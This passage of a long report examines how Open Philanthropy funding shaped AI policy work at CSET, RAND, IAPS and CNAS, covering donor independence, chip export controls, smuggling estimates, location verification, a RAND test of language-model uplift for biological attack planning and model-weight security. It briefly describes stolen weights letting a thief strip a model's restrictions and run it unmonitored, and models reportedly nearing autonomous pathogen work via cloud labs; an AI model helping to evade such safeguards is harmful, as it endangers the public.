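CSET probably made the controls on chip-making machines easier to design and defend, because it had published a detailed map of the supply chain before most people in Washington were interested. The evidence falls well short of showing that CSET directed the whole policy. Sullivan and others had their own reasons for wanting to slow China down, and the policy they chose was harsher than the one CSET's staff had proposed.

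The case is also hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's worry about the pursuit of technological superiority, because CSET's most famous research helped show how the United States could keep its superiority. Khan told the Senate that controls would ensure that democracies led in advanced chips, though in the same testimony he recommended looking for ways to work with China and avoid "races to the bottom." Jacobin found this contradictory. The two aims are compatible if a secure lead lets the United States take its time over safety, but they conflict if the controls convince China that it is in a race.

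### How much of the work concerned catastrophe

Catastrophic risk from AI has been a small part of CSET's output. In 2023 the center divided its research into five lines: military and other security uses of AI, the reliability of AI systems, American competitiveness, the workforce, and technology in rival countries, mainly China. CSET now lists ten research areas, including biotechnology and supply chains, and none is named for catastrophic risk.

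CSET's review of 2023 mentions seven occasions on which its staff testified to Congress or other official bodies. Five concerned China's schools and workforce, foreign talent programs, North Korea's hackers, the Energy Department's role in AI, and intellectual property. In the other two, Murdick discussed how to govern AI generally, and one of these dealt mainly with AI's risks. The center's four most widely read pieces of 2024 explained how language models work, how an American army corps adopted AI, how Chinese experts see AI in warfare, and how Huawei's AI chips tested the export controls.

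Much of the remaining work has even less to do with human extinction. The workforce team studied immigration, training and science degrees, and says it helped shape policy at the Department of Homeland Security. Other researchers studied high school cybersecurity competitions and vaccine manufacturing.

CSET worked on AI safety from early on, and Toner wrote much of its research on the subject. CSET's page *Helen Toner* lists a series of introductions to technical safety problems, a paper on accidents and another on the amount of safety research being published. In July 2023 the center held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of frontier models. Toner also ran CSET's own grant program for technical research. One grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged a test in 2024 that let the British government examine a model from the AI company Anthropic without exposing the company's secrets.

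No published count shows what share of CSET's work concerned catastrophic risk, and the boundary is blurry. A study of Chinese chip-making might matter for such risk if governments can one day use control over chips to limit who builds dangerous models, but most readers in 2021 would have seen it as a study of trade and military competition. Even on a generous definition, someone who read everything CSET published would learn much more about China and the labor market than about catastrophic risk.

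### One donor and the claim of independence

In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described CSET as "funded almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy. CSET's list of donors supports this. At the end of 2023 it showed Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $100 million. The next largest donors, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, had each given between $1 million and $6 million. The list gives ranges instead of exact amounts, and the ranges for all donors other than Open Philanthropy add up to between about $4.8 million and $22.4 million. Open Philanthropy had therefore committed between 82 and 95 percent of the total.

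Tessa Baker, a spokesperson for CSET, told Politico that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms. Murdick argued that the large grant gave the center more freedom. He said many think tanks depend on short project grants, each with a report due at the end, whereas his researchers could choose the most important topics and spend longer on them.

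The range of CSET's work supports Baker, since Open Philanthropy would hardly have picked high school competitions as a project. CSET has also published a finding at odds with a common view among people worried about advanced AI, that computing power is the main driver of progress. After surveying more than 400 AI researchers, it concluded that "the main resource is the human." This finding also weakens the case for controlling chips, which was CSET's best-known subject.

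But a funder can have influence without choosing individual projects. Open Philanthropy backed a founder whose views it knew, agreed on the center's mission in writing and decided whether to renew the money. Baker told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to pursue the mission "stated in the letters of the grant agreement." Researchers who know that one organization pays for nearly everything may avoid subjects that would annoy it, even if nobody asks them to. CSET's conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent this. They require employees to disclose outside interests, which managers review regularly and at the start of each project, and they allow for recusal. The rules can catch an analyst who owns shares in a chip company, but recusal could not address the whole center's dependence on the donor that paid almost all the salaries.

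Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* recommended CSET to the entrepreneurs Founders Pledge advises on giving, but it relied partly on Open Philanthropy's research and disclosed that Open Philanthropy also funded the group. The only public example it gave of CSET's influence was the Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI. CSET researchers had attended the drafting workshops, and the supporting documents listed two of them as consultants, but Founders Pledge found no detailed study of their contributions.

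None of this shows that Open Philanthropy changed a CSET finding, and no critic has produced an example. The stronger criticism is that CSET depended so heavily on one funder that the funder could have closed the largest AI policy center in Washington by declining to renew a grant.

### After the founding money

CSET expected the 2021 grant to last through 2025, and by the end of 2023 Murdick was promising to diversify its funding. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced that Toner would succeed him on September 2, 2025. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, took over while the center was learning to operate without Open Philanthropy's large grants. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but by July CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

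CSET did not name Open Philanthropy among the donors it thanked for gifts in 2025. The largest donors, at $1 million or more each, were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation were among those who gave between $100,000 and $1 million. CSET might still have been spending earlier grants from Open Philanthropy, so its absence from the list does not prove that it has stopped supporting the center.

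It is also unclear how much of Open Philanthropy's funding CSET has replaced. The three grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. The gifts listed for 2025 add up to at least $2.4 million, but the top category has no upper limit, so the total could be far higher. CSET's staff appears to have shrunk, perhaps by a fifth. It had 63 full-time employees in 2023, and its July 2026 staff page lists 56 people, seven of them non-resident fellows or affiliates, though the two counts may not use the same definition.

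The new corporate donors raise a different problem because, unlike Open Philanthropy, they sell products that CSET's recommendations affect. Apple and the defense contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $100,000 in 2025, and Nvidia, whose chips are the main target of the export controls, gave less than $15,000. CSET's running list of donors also includes Microsoft, Scale AI and a safety fund linked to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. CSET now also invites companies to join a membership program. Most of the corporate gifts are tiny compared with what Open Philanthropy gave, and no single company could close the center by withdrawing its support.

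There is little sign so far that Nvidia's money has softened CSET's views on chips. CSET lists an article by its researcher Sam Bresnick arguing that looser restrictions on exports to China would harm the United States in the long run.

After a strategic review in 2025, Toner chose four priorities: the American and Chinese technology industries, the military's use of AI, a new tool for tracking scientific research, and the security and governance of frontier AI. CSET plans to expand its work on the last of these, which is closest to Open Philanthropy's original concern. It had already held a private workshop in 2025 on AI systems that do AI research, and published a report on where the experts agreed and what evidence might settle their disagreements.

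## RAND and its technology and security policy center

Open Philanthropy's other large investment in research funded new programs at RAND, an organization that was already 74 years old, rather than a new institution like CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). A year later, Schneider noted in an interview with Matheny, *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, that RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue.

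RAND already had resources that a new center would need years to build. Officials across the government brought it their questions, it had its own graduate school, and Matheny believed it ran more classified war games than any other think tank. Its researchers choose most of their own projects and often move between them, so a new program could recruit from existing staff. RAND's procedures were a drawback. Matheny told Schneider that he had to be careful with structural changes because they affected 2,000 people and would take a lot of effort to undo.

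### Why a gift differs from a project grant

Most RAND research starts with a question from a paying client, often a federal agency. Matheny said that sponsors "own the question" and RAND owns the results. RAND's staff sometimes tell a client that it has asked the wrong question, and Matheny estimated that they change the client's mind about a third of the time. A project grant from a foundation works similarly. The foundation and the grantee agree on a subject and a budget, and the foundation can later compare the work with what it paid for.

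Discretionary gifts like those from Open Philanthropy also let RAND choose the research question. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money as CSET or the early RAND had, although it made up a smaller share of the budget. He attributed this to foundations and to some ambitious projects for clients such as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

This freedom makes it harder for a donor to steer a particular study and for outsiders to find out who paid for one. RAND's 2024 report on protecting AI models, discussed below, attributes its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" and doesn't name them. It thanks Holden Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and "strategic thinking". Karnofsky is Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and was still its director of AI strategy in October 2023. That doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy paid for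 the report or shaped its findings, but readers can't tell from the funding statement whether it did.

RAND says it screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains staff to avoid them, requires disclosure and puts its publications through quality review. The 2024 report on protecting AI models had two peer reviewers, one from RAND and one from CNAS, which also receives money from Open Philanthropy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, told Politico that "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. A 2026 report from the same part of RAND goes further than the 2024 report by pointing readers to a full list of donors and stating that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. However, a full list does not show which donor paid for which study.

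The safeguards mostly protect RAND's research findings and have much less effect on which questions it studies. Open Philanthropy had left that choice to RAND's president, whom it knew well.

RAND as a whole could easily have done without Open Philanthropy's money. The three gifts of 2023, including the one for biosecurity, totaled $26 million, at most about 7 percent of one year's revenue, whereas Open Philanthropy had committed more than four-fifths of CSET's money. RAND's new programs were more vulnerable to losing such funding. RAND says donors support much of the research at the center that now does this work, so its analysts may depend on philanthropy far more than their colleagues in health or education do.

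### What the gifts started

The technology policy training program appears to be the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, for which Matheny was inviting applications in 2023. Fellows choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spend the rest on policy analysis for officials, which can bring them into contact with people as senior as an assistant secretary of defense. Few research jobs offer that mix, and it suited a funder that wanted to train people before it knew which policies it favored.

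The money for the Pardee RAND Graduate School, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, supported an older way of entering the same profession. Many RAND researchers teach there, and its students work on RAND projects. The China center still exists as the RAND China Research Center. The fourth item, the research fund, was to produce information for policymakers on emerging technology and security, which could also describe almost all of the other programs' work.

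The Technology and Security Policy Center, known as TASP, became the best-known of the new programs. It was running by September 2023, when its director, Jeff Alstott, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Open Philanthropy's description of its October 2023 gift does not name the center, but Matheny later gave the center all of a $6 million gift.

Alstott had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. According to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website, he held posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and before that in the intelligence community. He also ran a technology forecasting program at the National Science Foundation while at RAND. Like CSET's founders, he could talk to national security officials as a former colleague.

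TASP studied how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses change competition and threats between countries. In 2025 RAND advertised for technical AI policy researchers at the center, offering $88,000 to $145,200 for fixed-term posts in Washington. Temporary contracts make sense for a center that depends on gifts, because future gifts are uncertain.

A second RAND center, the Meselson Center, worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. That center, rather than TASP, produced the report on protecting AI models, although Alstott co-wrote it. A RAND study of AI and biological weapons came from neither center, and RAND lists it under its Acquisition and Technology Policy Program. These are two of RAND's most important AI studies from the period, but they can't simply be counted as products of the money given to TASP.

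### Did language models help people plan biological attacks?

By 2023, many people worried that chatbots would give terrorists the knowledge to build a biological weapon. Alstott's testimony that September stressed biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said it "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." There was little experimental evidence either way. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet.

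The researchers formed 12 teams of three, each meant to combine experience in strategy, biology and language models. The teams played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model the study called A, and one had the internet and a different model, called B. Both models were available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

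Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. The experts first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to argue about them before giving final scores.

The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. It gives a lower score than an ordinary average would to a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 has an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of √(9 × 1) = 3. The lower score is appropriate because an attack needs both parts to work.

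| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a model did slightly worse on average, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64 percent of the time if models made no difference (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range the judges called satisfactory.

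With so few teams, however, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Dividing the 0.22-point gap by the study's t-value of 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45 points, or a 95 percent margin of roughly one point either way. The data therefore fit anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, which would not be trivial for a plan that scores 3.5.

Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams mattered much more than access to a model, and they wanted more teams in any future test. The results of three extra teams support this view. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and although both had a model, they finished last and third from last among all 15 teams. The third, whose members had extensive experience with language models, had the highest score, which the researchers attributed to the members'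 own reading and not to the model. Its score is hard to compare with the others because only four experts judged its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The test also may not have shown everything the models knew. Model A refused many requests, so its users often went back to ordinary web searches. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers. A model that refuses to help may still contain dangerous knowledge, and a later version, or one without the same restrictions, might provide it. The study also covered only planning, and the researchers expected laboratory work to be harder still.

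RAND's 2024 report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could assist with, but warned that the study had not measured how far beyond. That was a fair reading of a small experiment. Publicizing the result also counts as evidence of RAND's independence, since an organization that wanted to alarm Congress about AI and biology would have had little reason to do so.

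The finding is now out of date. In July 2026 Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's current center for this work, said that models "couldn't really do much" when the center began its evaluations three years earlier. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he said that models could now use cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments on instructions sent remotely, to design and make potentially concerning products without human involvement. He said they were getting closer to being able to synthesize pathogens on their own.

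Nevo, speaking in an interview, gave no scores. His center's test was also different, since operating a laboratory as an AI agent is much harder than helping three people write a plan as a chatbot. He added that tests using agents had revealed abilities that earlier methods missed. The teams in the 2024 study worked through a chat window, so its result is an even weaker guide to current models.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated 13 of the 57 "red," meaning a high priority for safeguards. Many of the riskiest tools were open source, so a company could not cut off access by closing a user's account.

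### Protecting model weights

The report on protecting AI models had a more lasting effect. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they contain most of what makes it valuable. RAND (2024) cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights could avoid that cost and run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief could also remove the developer's restrictions and use the model without being monitored.

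*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might steal weights, including some that rely on employees or physical access. Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts for it. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security staff, people from the security industry and insider-threat specialists. The team generally required evidence that someone had used a method successfully in the real world, but accepted some newer methods if most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

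They sorted attackers into five categories, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced national intelligence operations, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each category. They used the answers to define five security levels, each with example defenses. A company could use the levels to work out what it would need to stop a particular kind of attacker, and a regulator could ask for a level without designing the defenses itself.

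Some of the advice in *Securing AI Model Weights* was simple. Companies should keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them, watch for disloyal or careless insiders, and hire outsiders to try to steal them. The report estimated that companies could do most of this within about a year, and said that frontier companies had not yet done all of it. It also said that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the strongest attackers, and that the necessary defenses might take five years to develop.

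The scores depend on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed sharply on some points. The report also leaves open the more controversial question of which models are dangerous enough to need protection. This probably made it easier to use, because a security team could adopt its levels without accepting any claim about human extinction.

RAND says that many frontier AI companies now use Nevo's work as a security standard, though a company can use the standard without reaching its higher levels. The center has since advised the American government and AI companies on how to build data centers that could withstand attacks by even the most capable states.

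A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the five levels to the techniques that companies use to build better models, which are harder to protect than weights. Weights are huge files that a company can lock in a few places, whereas an employee can give away a valuable technique in conversation or at a conference. The paper lists 44 ways to obtain such secrets, and the experts consulted for it rated methods that exploit people as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

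The follow-up's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know everything. At the two highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. The follow-up accepts that such rules would disrupt research, but does not say whether the protection justifies the disruption. It also qualifies the 2024 report, because a country that obtained the techniques could close much of the gap without stealing any weights.

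### Staff doubts about objectivity

At an all-hands meeting in October 2023, RAND employees raised concerns about its work on AI, and Politico's Brendan Bordelon obtained a recording. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reported that some feared RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy after it accepted Open Philanthropy's money. Their concerns became public in December, when Politico also reported RAND's role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

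RAND said publicly that the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations. Hiday had already rejected the claim that work on distant dangers would distract lawmakers from present ones. He said analysts "can, and should," discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects.

Bordelon did not think this solved the problem. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often set few conditions beyond the area it wanted a grantee to work on. He argued that choosing the area was enough to cause the problem, because when many think tanks are paid to study the same danger, officials hear about it repeatedly and may mistake the repetition for agreement based on evidence. He also said the money made people in Washington reluctant to criticize this focus on the record.

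RAND's published work gives some support to both sides. The study of biological attacks found no measurable effect from AI. In 2025 four RAND researchers examined six ways AI might cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to do so directly. These conclusions are evidence that RAND does not simply tell a donor what it wants to hear. But both studies were about catastrophes, so they do little to answer Bordelon's complaint about which questions receive money.

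Matheny's approach to hiring may also explain why some staff worried about a change in culture. He told Schneider that RAND's interviews for some roles, particularly those focused on long-term issues, included a question about compassion toward future generations. An employee who already suspected that RAND was selecting for a movement's beliefs might have found the question troubling, though plenty of people who have never heard of longtermism would answer it happily. In the same interview, Matheny said researchers had been "really enthusiastic" about taking on big problems with less bureaucracy. The recording shows that at least some of them had doubts, but it doesn't show how many did.

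Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), took up the criticism in September 2024 in a letter to Matheny about RAND's role in the executive order and its connections to AI companies. He asked RAND to identify everyone whom another organization had paid for their work at RAND since January 2021. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of these companies; Moskovitz and Tuna finance it. His request for names was more reasonable, because RAND hosted fellows whose salaries came from elsewhere.

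### The center in 2026

TASP merged with the Meselson Center on October 1, 2025, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Nevo is its founding director. Before joining RAND, he led a Google team that used machine learning to forecast floods. RAND's *Staff* page lists separate heads for AI policy, AI security, biological risk and the overlap between AI and biology, and does not include Alstott among the center's leaders. A recent RAND job advertisement described two AI security teams with more than 15 researchers.

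CAST belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which also includes the China center and a newer center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, took over the division in March 2026, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Matheny was still RAND's president then.

The center's eight research areas include computing power, AI's demand for energy, AI security and resilience to biological disasters. One covers "mirror life," a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all humans, animals and plants. Another aims to build AI analysts that can do the center's own research. The center also runs Canary, a project to evaluate the biological risks of AI, with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

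Catastrophic risks are much more prominent in this list than in CSET's. RAND's program was therefore closer to Open Philanthropy's own concerns, although Open Philanthropy had attached the fewest conditions to its money there. Matheny had led both institutions, so his interests alone cannot explain the difference. Timing probably explains part of it. He founded CSET when few officials took such risks seriously, while RAND's programs developed after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for congressional hearings.

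## The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and grants to established think tanks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of a team at Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism that also studies subjects such as shrimp farming. The team had 11 people in June 2023, according to *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (Aird, 2023). By early October it was publishing as IAPS. It started without government clients like RAND's or a host university like CSET's.

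Rethink Priorities was the new institute's fiscal sponsor. According to IAPS, Rethink Priorities' operations department handled the administration, and the institute answered to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS therefore started with researchers, a payroll and half-finished papers, while CSET had started with two people. Rethink Priorities (2023) thought the work would have more effect under a separate name. Michael Aird, who co-led the team, had already written that the team needed a stronger "brand" and more contacts outside its own network.

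### Long reports and quick answers

IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists three teams. One studied AI policy and standards in the United States, including how to set up an agency for advanced AI and keep its rules up to date. Another worked on international agreements and on China. The third worked on compute governance, the use of control over computing hardware to influence who can build or run advanced AI, and on what terms.

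The teams wrote long papers based on their own research agendas, and short papers and briefings for officials who needed an answer soon. Aird's team had moved toward quick work in 2023, partly because AI was changing so fast that long strategic studies went out of date. Officials also wanted more from the team than its staff could supply. Aird thought the team should advocate particular proposals somewhat more than before, but still spend most of its effort working out which proposals were good.

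Much of the team's work was unpublished, though it offered to share some on request. IAPS continued to do both public and nonpublic work, so its published papers give an incomplete picture of what it did. Officials may be more willing to ask frank questions if the answers will stay private, but outsiders can't check the accuracy of a private memo or see whether an official followed it.

### How many chips could smugglers get into China?

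The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the October 2022 export controls on China, did not know where exported AI chips ended up. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated how many banned chips smugglers were already bringing into the country, and how many they could bring in during 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state made a serious attempt and the United States took no new measures.

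| Estimate | Central figure | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips smuggled in 2023 | Hundreds | 25 to 5,000 |
| Possible in 2025, overall | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Possible in 2025, through shell companies placing small orders | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 |
| Possible in 2025, through cloud companies acting as fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 |

For the last estimate, they imagined smugglers setting up real cloud companies in third countries, buying chips in bulk and shipping most of them to China. They assumed that each company would buy about 8,000 chips a year, divert 80 percent and lose 2 percent of those on the way, so it would deliver about 6,300 (8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98). The scheme would add only about 3 percent to the cost of a chip, which surprised them. Their overall figure is lower than this scenario's, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder than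 it looks.

The ranges are so wide that an official could use them to justify almost any level of concern. Still, Grunewald and Aird were confident that Congress should add roughly $50 million to BIS's budget, which was $191 million in 2023, and that BIS should set up a registry of exported AI chips. Exporters would record each chip's serial number, its user and the building where it was supposed to be kept.

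Inspectors could then pick chips at random and ask the owners to show them or mail them in. The report said that checking 500 out of a million exported chips would give 90 percent confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 or more. If inspectors can always tell when a chip is missing, about 230 checks would be enough for that confidence. With 10,000 of a million chips gone, each check has a 99 percent chance of picking a chip that is still in place, so the chance that 500 checks all miss the smuggling is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Grunewald and Aird estimated that the registry and inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million a year.

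They suggested four other measures for further study: stricter checks on buyers, export licenses for sales to certain third countries, an interagency program, and help for Southeast Asian governments that wanted to check buyers themselves. They thought all six measures together would cut the chance of smugglers obtaining more than 25,000 chips in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less. They did not expect better enforcement to harm relations with China and thought it mattered less than the controls themselves, though a reviewer who knew more about the subject was less sure of the second point.

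### From a private memo to a CNAS paper

The six recommendations came from a memo that Erich Grunewald had written with Tim Fist of CNAS, the defense think tank, and circulated privately to policymakers. On October 24, 2023, 20 days after the IAPS report, CNAS (2023) published a paper on the same subject. Fist led the work and Grunewald co-authored it, according to IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*.

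This was close to what Aird had planned in June. His team's work on American regulation would at first support contacts who had, in his words, "the connections and mainstream credibility to influence policy directly." CNAS, where Alan Estevez had presented the 2022 controls, had both. Grunewald had worked on both the IAPS and CNAS papers, but a reader who found similar proposals in them might have taken these for two independent judgments. Open Philanthropy was already funding CNAS, and it made its first grant to IAPS three months later.

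The Commerce Department tightened the controls that October, but there is no public evidence that the memo or either paper caused the change. Grunewald and Aird noted that in August Nvidia had disclosed new limits on its sales to some customers outside China, including in the Middle East. The government was therefore moving toward one of their six proposals before they published it.

Grunewald and Aird correctly predicted that smuggling would grow, but their forecast was probably much too low. *Chip smuggling*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, judged that the prediction of larger smuggling efforts "appears to have been borne out." In a June 2025 update, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*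 (2025). Even the low end is nearly twice what Grunewald and Aird had thought most likely for 2025.

The new figures are also uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quoted Grunewald's estimate that smuggled chips made up between 10 and 50 percent of China's capacity to train AI models. In the June paper, CNAS (2025) estimated the share at between 1 and 40 percent, with a median of 10 percent.

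### Checking a chip's location

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* examined how to determine a chip's actual location, which may differ from the one listed in a registry. Satellite positioning is precise, but a smuggler can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. IAPS preferred to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Tokyo within two milliseconds, the message and reply have traveled at most 400 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of Tokyo and can't be in China. A secret key in the chip proves that the answer came from that chip. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't send it faster than light. In practice, internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits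 in queues, so the method locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers. A smuggler with a fast private line could also mislead a system that expected ordinary delays.

IAPS thought that chip companies could probably add this feature through software for less than $1 million over several years. Its later estimates were higher. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, which is still small compared with the value of the chips. The debate has been more about time than cost. IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months, while some critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

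This research has the clearest path into government, although the evidence comes from IAPS itself. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) says that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, incorporated the institute's research on location verification. It also says that another bill, Stop Stealing Our Chips, used IAPS's proposal to reward or protect people who report violations to BIS, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on location checks and research priorities. These claims are plausible because the proposals are specific. But CNAS and others were promoting similar ideas, and IAPS credits earlier researchers with the idea of a chip registry. Whoever deserves the credit, Congress had clearly taken up the subject by July 2026, when Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that senators were expected to put three bills on AI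 chip exports into the annual defense bill.

Critics of compute governance object to its long-term effects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chips, and that the United States will lose its leverage once China can do so. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is more favorable to the approach, acknowledges that China had already retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chips. Grunewald and Aird expected Chinese chips to stay at least one generation behind for a decade. If they are right, controls could slow China for years, although even a better registry would not affect the chips China makes itself.

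### Donors, fellows and growth

IAPS was founded with a rule against taking money from for-profit organizations, or any other money that it believed might compromise its independence. The ban on for-profit money matters because IAPS writes about Nvidia's exports. CSET, which has no such ban, accepted a small gift from Nvidia in 2025. IAPS itself decides which other money might compromise its independence, and the rule doesn't limit how much it can depend on one foundation.

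IAPS relies on a few philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $11.5 million in general support over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The grant was three times the size of its two earlier grants combined. It also gave IAPS more freedom than those grants, which were for salaries and other operating costs. Public grant records don't show what share of IAPS's budget the new grant covers, but the share is probably large, since the institute had 11 staff two years earlier.

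IAPS hired ten people in 2025 and published eight major reports. It also chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. The 2026 fellowship ran from June 1 to August 21, according to Opportunities for Africans, which lists such programs. Fellows could work remotely after two weeks together in Washington, and applicants could have either a technical or a policy background. Fellows worked on policy projects, whereas Horizon places its fellows in host offices. The program lets IAPS assess possible future employees with little commitment, but three months is a short time for a beginner to produce useful research.

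The institute's language has changed as it has grown. In 2023 Aird wrote that his team worked to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* now emphasizes national security, competition with China and protecting innovation, although it also mentions superintelligence. The institute's teams cover frontier security, compute policy and international strategy. One recent paper examines foreign customers who rent advanced American chips remotely and so don't need to smuggle them. Another proposes steering automated research toward safety and security.

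### Paying for one expert at an existing think tank

Open Philanthropy could also support people who already worked at respected think tanks. In October 2020 it recommended $116,744 to CNAS for Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. CSET's launch grant was about 470 times as large. Scharre was a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and then wrote a well-known book about them, *Army of None*. CNAS already had an office, a press team and an audience in the military.

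CNAS had received similar grants before. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $260,000 for work on technological risks and national security. Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, investigated that grant. A $400,352 grant followed in 2018 for outreach on technological risk led by Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk Led by Richard Danzig*.

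The Scharre grant, a small planning grant and a 2021 working group on military AI brought the total to about $900,000 across five grants. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $5 million for a three-year program at CNAS, after watching the think tank handle small projects for almost five years.

Open Philanthropy also followed small initial grants with larger ones at other institutions. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation received $67,000 to plan projects on AI accidents during technological competition, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. A Longterm Wiki page lists a later grant of $365,361 to study scenarios in which AI affects stability between rival powers. The Wilson Center received funding for a pilot of its AI training program, then about seven times as much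 to run the program for two years.

Such grants can produce work quickly because the expert already has a job and colleagues. A foundation can also stop funding the work after a year without forcing the think tank to close. The think tank is protected too, since it can turn down a donor's idea and still pay its staff, which would be harder for IAPS.

The foundation has the most control at the start, when it chooses the person and the subject. It has little say over the think tank's other work, and a grant for one expert may have little lasting effect there if that expert leaves. Outside events can also disrupt a narrow project. According to Open Philanthropy, the 2021 CNAS working group was meant to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to prevent military AI from causing an accidental conflict. Five months after the award date, Russia invaded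 Ukraine, which probably made such meetings much harder to hold.

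## How the Horizon fellowship places staff in Congress and federal agencies

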